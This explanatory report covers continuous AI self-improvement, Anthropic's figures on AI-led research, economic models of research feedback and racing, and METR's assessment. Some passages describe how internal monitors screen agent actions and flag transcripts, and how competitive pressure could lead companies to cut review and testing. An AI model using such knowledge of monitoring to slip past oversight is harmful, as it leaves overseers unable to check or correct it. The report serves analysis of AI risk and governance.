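# Competitive incentives to build continuously self-improving AI, and whether its development could be restricted

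## What continuous self-improvement is and what a restriction would restrict

Continuous self-improvement means that an AI system improves itself, or helps people improve it, without long breaks between versions. It has become a practical subject because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, now use those models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. A company that does this faster than its rivals may gain a large commercial lead. People inside and outside these companies also worry that the process could become too fast for anyone to check, and some of them want to restrict it. People use the term for several different processes, so what a restriction would cover depends on which one they mean.

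The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic loop in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later popularised the terms "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) and "seed AI", meaning the system that would start the loop.

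### Three processes under one name

AI companies do not agree on what recursive self-improvement (RSI) means. Some count any case where AI helps improve models, and others count only AI that does all of that work autonomously, according to Associated Press' *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). The broader term "self-improving AI" covers at least three processes.

Continual learning means that a model updates its own parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) from new data after its developer deploys it. Spam filters and recommendation systems have worked roughly like this for years. As of December 2026, the frontier models that the argument is about, those behind the large chatbots and coding agents, generally do not. The developer trains the parameters, freezes them, and serves the same copy to everyone until a new version replaces it. An assistant that remembers a customer's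 preferences typically stores them as text and reads the text again later, with its parameters unchanged.

In automated AI research, AI systems do the coding, experiments and analysis that produce new AI systems. This already happens. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In September, Anthropic graded its research and development task by task in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The scale runs from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement). At level 3, the AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4, it leads, and a person supervises and approves.

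*Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026, up from essentially none in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured reached level 5. The exact percentages are less reliable than the upward trend. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude studied how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded them, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

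The third process, full RSI, is a closed loop in which AI systems design and train their successors without human researchers. Judging by the public evidence, nobody has it. "We are not there yet", Anthropic wrote in June. According to a summary on the website Globaia, the evaluation nonprofit METR examined the company between August and October and found that AI still could not make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". The inquiry covered one company, and METR did not have unrestricted access to its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. People disagree widely about how far off the closed loop is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in November that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were a couple of months away.

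A loop without human researchers could still have human overseers. Anthropic describes a future in which models run a "virtual lab" and people put most of their effort into validating its output. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, argues that developers must avoid RSI "without human oversight" (Kaplan, 2026). That condition would allow such a lab, but a ban on full RSI would not.

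### How a company makes a generation

A generation is one round of training that yields a clearly more capable model than the last. It is usually divided into five stages: pretraining, later training, testing, internal use and release. Epoch AI warns that even the split into pretraining and later training is too simple, and its own inventory lists more than sixty tasks. The five stages are still the easiest way to see where AI has taken over the work and where something interrupts the process.

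Much of the work comes before the big training run, when researchers try changes on small models and keep what helps. Claude is now very good at this when somebody else has set the goal. In one test that Anthropic repeats with each release, the model gets code that trains a small AI model and must make it run faster without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (The company cautions against reading these multiples as speedups of real training.)

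Choosing the goal is a different skill, which Anthropic tested on 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and had another Claude judge whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Mythos Preview's step won 64% of the time. But on 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The 64% figure is therefore some evidence of how well models do when a researcher has gone off course, but much weaker evidence of whether they could replace the researcher.

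In pretraining, the next stage, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and developers track its "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts. This takes a great deal of computing power and time. It is a physical break, because even an AI that writes perfect code has to wait for the chips to finish. AI does help keep the runs going. After a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to investigate. Claude found the obscure debugging flag responsible in about two hours, and the company estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

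Later training makes the raw model useful, largely through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In an important variety that uses verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem in mathematics or code and a program checks the answer, so no person has to grade each attempt. Training then makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. A developer can also rerun this stage on the same pretrained base to release an improved version without repeating pretraining, the slowest step.

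Staff may already be working with a new model while their company and outside evaluators test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before its public release. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research employees about how much Mythos Preview raised their output. The company did not unveil the model until April, and then declined to release it publicly because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. A model can therefore speed up research on its successors while customers have no access to it.

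People don't seem to interrupt the work very often during internal use. In August, about 30,000 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) were doing research and engineering at Anthropic. An automatic monitor checked their actions beforehand and blocked roughly one in 47,000, according to IT之家. A later check flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to human reviewers. Human code review slows the work more, and Anthropic describes it as a new bottleneck. The company has also built an automated reviewer, and found in a retrospective analysis that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site.

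A company could remove some of these interruptions more easily than others. It cannot improve a model's judgement or make chips run faster just by deciding to, but it can choose tomorrow to review less code by hand or shorten its tests. A company that fears falling behind has a reason to do so.

### The dispute over the word "self"

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Every improvement loop needs a signal that distinguishes better results from worse ones, and automating the loop means trusting a machine-made signal in place of a person's judgement. Such signals exist for code and mathematics but mostly not for deciding which question is worth asking, and progress on the checkable tasks does not show that models are advancing on the others. Salvaggio also doubts that many copies of one model can supply the variety that research needs. He expects copies left in a closed loop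 to converge.

His best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, and had the human researchers grade the results. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at the rest, failing to use feedback and pursuing obviously fruitless paths for too long.

This is a good objection to describing present systems as full RSI, but a much weaker one to the idea of automated AI research, where the thing that improves is a company whose people supply the missing judgement. Anthropic argues that progress would still compound if Claude never acquired good research taste, because each person would steer far more work than before. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that a more grounded kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, since people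 use one generation of models to write code for the next. If he is right, a law that banned "self-improvement" without defining it would either outlaw ordinary practice or be meaningless.

### What a rule could target

A rule could apply to computing power, a model's training run, its internal use for research, its release, or updates after release.

Internal use is the most direct target for a restriction, because automated AI research happens there. But the reach of a ban would depend heavily on what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, a question Lorica raises. By Anthropic's figures, a ban on research in which AI does large chunks of the work would cover more than 90% of the company's research and development as its staff now do it, while a ban on fully autonomous research would cover none. A waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones, partly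 avoids this problem by fixing a date, though someone must still define "improve".

A rule could limit the size or the result of a training run. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. A limit based only on loss would therefore leave a large gap. Salvaggio credits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for much of the recent gain in coding, the skill automated research uses most.

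Computing power is an attractive target for restrictions because it is physical and scarce. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, argued in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that automating research would not drive enormous progress without more computing power. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the nonprofit Forethought Research, agreed that limited compute was the strongest objection to a runaway loop, but worried that AI might find ways to get more out of the same chips. If it did, a fixed cap on computing power would restrict AI development less each year, even if everyone complied.

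Rules on release protect customers and the public from a dangerous product. They do little to limit the self-improvement loop, as Mythos Preview shows, and they might make outside scrutiny harder. Davidson suggested that companies could prefer to keep their best models private once those models drive most of their research. Rules on updates after release mainly address continual learning. If a model changes every hour, Monday's test results may no longer hold on Friday. These rules would still let a company automate everything before launch.

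### When a barrier holds

A technical barrier holds if money and effort do not remove it. A legal or voluntary barrier depends on companies complying, on somebody noticing when one doesn't, and on the rule staying in place after the first time compliance seriously hurts a company.

In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never slow down. By September Musk had backed the idea of one, along with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, ABC News reports. Their support is slight evidence against Giansiracusa's prediction, because endorsing a slowdown is much easier than complying with one.

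Breaches are hard to detect because, as Anthropic puts it, training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and their inputs have many other uses. Commercial secrecy makes detection harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic invited METR in but still redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers.

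A restriction is hardest to follow when a company believes that a rival is about to pull ahead, or that it could pull ahead itself by breaking the rule. Anthropic writes that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead, which makes the incentive to defect quietly "enormous". It adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. If a rule leaves these open, each company can settle them in its own favour when the stakes are highest. The stakes depend on how much a lead in self-improvement is worth.

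## Economic theory of the lead that self-improvement gives and the race it starts

A lead in self-improvement is worth much more if it grows. Suppose one company automates its AI research before the others do. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, the company pulls ahead for a while, then slows down, and its rivals close in. If the improvements speed up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty, the company keeps accelerating and the gap widens. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Economists have tried to work out when he would be right and how companies that agree with him would behave.

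### When improvement speeds itself up

Most of this work starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let $A$ be the level of a company's software, meaning roughly how much useful AI work it gets out of a given stock of chips, and let $R$ be its research effort. Then

$$\text{growth rate of } A = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $\delta$ sets the overall speed, $\lambda$ (at most 1) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the good ideas run out. As $A$ rises, $A^{-\beta}$ shrinks, so a team of fixed size makes slower and slower progress. Companies have kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more chips.

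Now let AI supply the effort. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures how strongly software feeds back into research. Putting this into the equation makes the growth rate proportional to $A^{\lambda\eta-\beta}$. If $\lambda\eta$ is larger than $\beta$, growth gets faster as the software improves, even if the company never adds another chip or another person. The usual way to write the condition is as a ratio, the returns to research:

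$$r = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1$$

When $r$ is below 1 progress slows down, and when it is exactly 1 progress stays exponential.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain $r$ more intuitively as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. In their example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

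Suppose the first doubling takes six months and $\beta = 1$. Each doubling then takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before, which is about 0.81 times at $r = 1.3$ and about 1.23 times at $r = 0.7$. The last column of the table adds a rival that follows the same path but starts six months later, so it is behind by a factor of two when the leader finishes its first doubling.

| $r$ | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total months | Leader's software relative to the rival's at that point |
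|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 6.0, 4.9, 4.0, 3.2, 2.6 | 21 | about 4 times |
| 1.0 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 30 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 6.0, 7.4, 9.1, 11.2, 13.8 | 47 | about 1.35 times |

(Eth and Davidson get 1.35 rather than 1.23 for the slowdown at $r = 0.7$, because they define a doubling of software as whatever doubles AI's research output, which makes $\beta$ equal to $1/r$. The direction is the same.)

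The rival is six months behind in every row, but the gap in capability grows when $r$ is above 1 and shrinks when $r$ is below 1. Customers pay for capability, so the leader's advantage grows or shrinks with that gap. The example assumes that the rival can't copy anything, but how long leads last in practice depends heavily on how much rivals can copy.

At $r = 1.3$ the doublings get so short that infinitely many would fit into 32 months. This can't happen, because a fixed set of chips limits how far software can improve, and Eth and Davidson expect $r$ to fall as software approaches that limit. But the commercial incentive to automate first does not depend on an intelligence explosion being possible, since a company can gain a great deal even with $r$ below 1. In another of their examples, $r$ is only 0.7 and software is doubling every month when full automation starts. The company still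 improves its software about thirtyfold in a little under a year before progress fades.

### Estimates of the feedback

No AI system yet does all of a company's research, so economists have to infer $r$ from history by dividing the rate at which software improved by the rate at which research effort grew. Eth and Davidson draw on estimates by Epoch AI, which put $r$ at 1.4 for image recognition (0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. They then adjust upward for kinds of progress that these figures leave out, and arrive at a best guess of about 1 to 4. That range depends heavily on the two adjustments, each of which could double the estimate and neither of which comes from a direct measurement.

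The simple model also treats research as a quantity that one can always buy more of. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that enough first-year computer science students could then replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits the feedback into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much work a chip does on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the company has a huge supply of AI labour held up by the tasks that still need people. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

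Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both were above 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The efficiency figure is fragile, because a defensible change in how research effort is counted can move it from above 1, where progress speeds up, to below 1, where it slows down. The estimate divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86 (both in logarithms), but staff are only part of research effort. If half of the effort were computing power, and that grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, roughly 3.3-fold a year, the same division would give about 0.9.

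Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how much a small gain in AI capability raises the productivity of AI research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Progress would accelerate by itself if each point made research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is 9%. They took the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported from using Claude and spread it over the 16 points that Claude had gained since February 2025.

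They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true number below 9%. But 9% is an average over a period that began when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help, and they expect the effect of each point to be growing. An average below the threshold is therefore decent evidence that acceleration was not self-sustaining over that period, but weak evidence about whether it will be in the next year.

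In a note that METR (2026) published on July 22, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's nine authors, called the calibration very loose and a first draft. They listed several ways in which an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data and computing power, but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They concluded that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They were least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. This is also the link that a company controls most directly when it decides how much research to hand over to AI.

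A company that wins the race to automate research might gain a much smaller lead in revenue, because the self-improvement loop only needs AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues show that this narrow ability could accelerate while broader, more saleable abilities do not, for instance because training data for them runs short. Progress could also speed up only temporarily, until AI exhausts the gains from the parts of research it is good at. For example, if low-level code already runs at 50% of the chip's limit, no AI can make it more than twice as fast.

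### What scarce computing power does to the loop

The derivation above assumed that more AI researchers always mean more research. But AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If a million of them have to share the same experimental cluster, most may add very little.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, between thinking and computing power, or how easily more of one makes up for a shortage of the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, good planning can replace missing experiments. If it is below 1, computing power limits research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu show that in that case software can only take off if ideas become easier to find as it improves. They consider this condition fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to set off an explosion.

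They estimated $\sigma$ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined chips and staff between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to salaries over that decade, and the companies moved heavily towards chips. On this measure $\sigma$ is about 2.58, so chips and staff are good substitutes. They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments close to the size of the company's best model. Models had grown so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to staff, even as chips became cheaper. This gave a $\sigma$ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

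The two answers come from the same 27 observations, and neither deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing power went to research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went to training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They concede that this more or less assumes a constant number of frontier experiments, and that their estimate of zero could therefore be badly wrong. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong would matter only if the true ratio changed over the ten years studied, but that's hard to rule out when two sources disagree this much about one company in one year.

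A disagreement about whether useful experiments have to be big underlies the statistics. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more of them. They also expect AI researchers to catch bugs before a run starts, stop bad runs early, and learn from small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Whitfill and Wu's second version challenges the first point. An algorithm that reduces the computing power experiments need also makes the best model bigger in effect, so if experiments must keep up with the best model, a company can run no more of them than before. Eth and Davidson accept in a footnote that this could happen. The GPT-4 result is good evidence that small experiments can teach a lot about scaling up a known method, but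 weaker evidence that they can show whether a new method works at all.

Even with unlimited chips, some research steps would have to happen in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example that no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to try a change before anyone can improve on it. He argues that standard models omit this constraint and allow arbitrarily fast progress with enough researchers. In his model, an explosion also requires rapid improvement in the technology for dividing and combining research. If that technology improves too slowly, automation raises the growth rate once, and it then stays constant. Trammell says that economists have barely studied how fast this limit on the speed of progress rises, and Tadepalli's 49% leaves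 out shortages of experimental and training chips, so the published estimates of $r$ are probably better read as what would happen without these constraints.

Money can ease the limit that chips place on self-improvement. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a loop in which higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces explosive growth within six years. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a single company can run a small version of this loop by using revenue from better models to buy chips. Scarce computing power makes the loop slower and more expensive, but companies still gain from a lead. It also gives an extra advantage to whichever company can use today's better model to pay for next year's chips.

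### How competition turns a prize into a race

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, published in a journal in 2016, is the best-known model of how companies act if they believe a lead is valuable. In the model, several teams compete to build a transformative AI first. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the safety level the winner chose. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

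Suppose two teams can see each other's skill, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If $e$ is 1, the trailing team gets nothing if it loses, so it will drop its safety to zero if that would let it win. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore set its own safety no higher than 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If $e$ is 0.5, the trailing team does reasonably well when a careful leader wins, so it stops lowering its safety sooner. The leader can then choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead in skill divided by $e$, up to a maximum of 1.

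A bigger lead therefore makes the leader safer, at least once a team has it. Adding teams increases the danger, because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. If skill is spread evenly over some range, the expected gap between the best and second-best is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the danger also increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A leader who can see that a rival is close has an added reason to cut safety.

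*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people over a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. When there are more firms, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

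The 2026 result about the number of firms is uncertain. It assumes a fixed pool of resources for the whole industry, so more firms means a smaller share for each. If new firms brought new money, the effect might be different. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), one of the same economists, additional players make everyone less reckless, and the danger comes from having at least two competitors. In both models, two firms are enough for a dangerous race, so reducing five frontier developers to two would not end it.

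The Chicago model also implies that, in a market with few firms, a cap on computing power could slow the race to AGI but make it more likely to end badly. In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because a firm that isn't short of chips can use some of them for safety.

### A two-firm example

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how much pressure a restriction would have to overcome. Two companies compete for a prize of 100, and each either paces itself or races. The chance of a disaster that destroys the prize is 5% if both pace themselves, 12% if one races, and 20% if both race. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win, but a company that races alone wins 90% of the time.

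The table gives one company's expected payoff. If both companies pace, each can expect half of the prize of 100 in the 95% of cases without a disaster, or 47.5. If only one races, it can expect 0.88 × 0.9 × 100, or 79.2, and the other can expect 8.8. If both race, each can expect 0.8 × 50, or 40.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company paces | 47.5 | 8.8 |
| Company races | 79.2 | 40 |

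Racing gives the higher payoff in both columns, so both companies race, and each gets 40 instead of 47.5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company would welcome a rule that bound them both but would break a promise that bound only itself. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita made a similar point to UChicago News about AI firms that call for regulation while they race. Even firms with no special public spirit may want common rules, because these would relieve the pressure on each of them.

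*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, and the table shows how they stand in this game. Companies cooperate more readily when they have little to gain by cheating on a cooperative rival and little to lose by cooperating alone, but here a company gains 31.7 by cheating and loses 38.7 by cooperating alone. Large shared gains from cooperating and large shared losses from a free-for-all also help, but pacing together beats racing together by only 7.5. The last factor, trust, doesn't help in this game, because a company that was certain its rival would pace would still race, for a payoff of 79.2 instead of 47.5.

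A fine can change that. Suppose the law makes any company that races pay an expected fine $F$. Against a pacing rival, racing brings 79.2 − $F$, which is worse than the 47.5 from pacing if $F$ is above 31.7. Against a racing rival, it brings 40 − $F$, which is worse than the 8.8 from pacing if $F$ is above 31.2. So if the expected fine is above 31.7, both companies pace whatever they think the other will do. This doesn't require them to trust each other, as long as they believe the fine will be enforced. An expected fine is the actual fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a regulator detects one breach in four, the actual fine has to be about 127, which is more than the whole prize, and a company that lost the race might be unable to pay it.

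A large private loss from disaster works in the same way. Suppose that in a disaster each company loses a further amount $D$ on top of the prize, through liability, ruin or harm to the people who run it. When the rival paces, racing raises the chance of disaster by 7 percentage points, from 5% to 12%, which cancels the gain of 31.7 only if $D$ is above about 453. When the rival races, the threshold is 390. The private loss would therefore have to be about four and a half times the prize before both companies reliably paced. At a loss of 250, two racing companies each expect a net loss of 10. As in the Chicago result, they race anyway, because a company that paced alone would expect a net loss of 21.2.

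*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and finds that the size of a shared catastrophe has no deterrent effect, because the loss appears on both sides of each player's decision and cancels out. The loss doesn't fully cancel in the two-firm game, because each company that joins the race adds 7 or 8 percentage points of risk. But if a second racer raised the risk by only one point, from 12% to 13%, the private loss would need to be about 35 times the prize to stop that company from joining. The argument that fear of disaster will restrain AI companies therefore depends on each company thinking that its own restraint makes a real difference to the risk.

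### Testing the assumptions

The 90% chance that a lone racer wins matters more than any other number in the game. If the chance is only 60%, its expected payoff from racing against a pacing rival is 52.8, and a fine of a little over 5 is enough to deter it. Below about 54%, a company gains nothing by racing. The same arithmetic holds if the percentages are market shares instead of chances of winning the whole market. How strong a restriction has to be therefore depends on how much of the market a faster company would capture. Under the feedback model, 90% might be reasonable if $r$ is well above 1 and there is little copying, but it looks much too high if $r$ is below 1 or rivals can copy quickly.

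Askell and colleagues note that companies which enter a market late can use the leader's research without paying for it, and that several studies find late entrants often do better than pioneers. They present their own analysis as the more pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about rival states, argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the two-firm game, this second point would reverse a company's choice. If a rival sees the racing and matches it almost at once, the company that races never gets 79.2. It gets 40, which is less than the 47.5 it had before.

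The game also assumes that both companies know the risks and agree about them, but in reality they don't. A company that believes racing adds no danger, so that the risk is 5% in every case, will pace only if the expected fine for racing is above 38. A much more worried company may not need a fine. If it believes that a lone racer causes disaster half of the time and two racers 60% of the time, it can expect only 45 from racing against a pacing rival, so it would rather pace. But if its rival races, it races too, because racing then brings 20 and pacing only 5. Two companies with these beliefs will therefore both pace if each trusts the other to do so. If a worried company faces an unworried one, however, the unworried one races, and so the worried one does too. Similarly, in Polborn's earlier model, the most reckless player alone determines how much recklessness the group can settle into.

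Firms can also choose speeds between racing and pacing, which changes the effect of one firm's restraint. In the two-firm game, a company that publicly committed to pacing would lose. In the Chicago model, where firms choose how much to spend on speed, a credible commitment by one firm to go slower leads its competitors to slow down as well, and everyone can end up better off. Which model is more realistic depends on how a company reacts when its rival slows down. Unilateral restraint does some good if the company slows down a little too, but only hands over the lead if the company sees a chance to take most of the market.

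Finally, the companies in this game play only once, but real AI companies release new models every few months and can punish each other. Suppose they play the same game repeatedly, and each paces until the other races, after which both race forever. A company that races then gains an extra 31.7 once and loses 7.5 in every later round. Ignoring the chance that a disaster ends the game early, pacing holds if each company values the next round at least 81% as much as the present one. A company that expects to be in business for decades could plausibly meet that requirement, provided it can tell when its rival has started to race.

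*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper that models the United States and China, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, repeated play, the prospect of decisive new weapons and the possibility of striking first all make competition worse. Companies don't launch preemptive strikes, so these findings apply to them only in part. But repeated play can sustain cooperation only if the loser of one round still matters in the next, and strong self-improvement could leave the loser too far behind to matter. At $r = 1.3$, a rival who was behind by a factor of two is behind by a factor of four less than two years later. Fear of catastrophe may shorten horizons further. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites work by the economists Growiec and Prettner, who find that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient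 and less willing to invest in reducing it.

Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no finish line. Companies would still want to hurry, especially when they were close together, but a company that lost one round could come back in the next, so each would have something to lose by breaking an agreement. This holds only if leads are short enough for a loser to recover, and the length of a lead has to be an assumption in the race models.

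## Measurements inside AI companies of how much AI speeds up AI research

The race models assume values for the speed of self-improvement and the length of a lead. Some of these values could be estimated from data that AI companies hold, such as the scores of unreleased models and the computing power used for each training run. Outsiders seldom see any of this data. A report on how the companies are working towards self-improving AI came out in October 2026, and Perrigo (2026) called it "a rare look" in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*. Three weeks after the report came out, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. METR said Anthropic had given it "unprecedented access".

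### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI usage. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. For those models, METR relied on scores that Anthropic supplied.

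Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. News coverage tended to omit the restriction to such tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, describes Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

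The part of the argument that METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Any single benchmark is a poor ruler for several years of progress, since early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. An index of this kind joins many benchmarks together by assuming that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows a curve:

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

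Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A statistical fit then finds the values that best match all the scores at once. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets half of it right. If $a_b$ is 1, a model one unit better gets 73%, and a model two units better gets 88%. The public version of the index combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

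METR estimated the rate of progress by plotting each model's capability against a date, fitting one line up to October 2025 and a steeper one afterwards, and comparing the slopes. For a model that Anthropic never released, the useful date is the day most employees could start using it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of alternative versions of METR's graph, gives a slope of about 29 points a year for the recent line. METR's main ratio of 1.9 therefore implies about 15 points a year before October 2025, so Anthropic has recently progressed about twice as fast as before.

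The ratio of 1.7 comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Other ways of analysing the scores give different ratios.

| Analysis | Recent rate relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other choices, such as how task difficulty is spread | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
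| Earlier estimate, before the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| dprkay's fit of a one-time jump followed by a steeper line | 1.63 |

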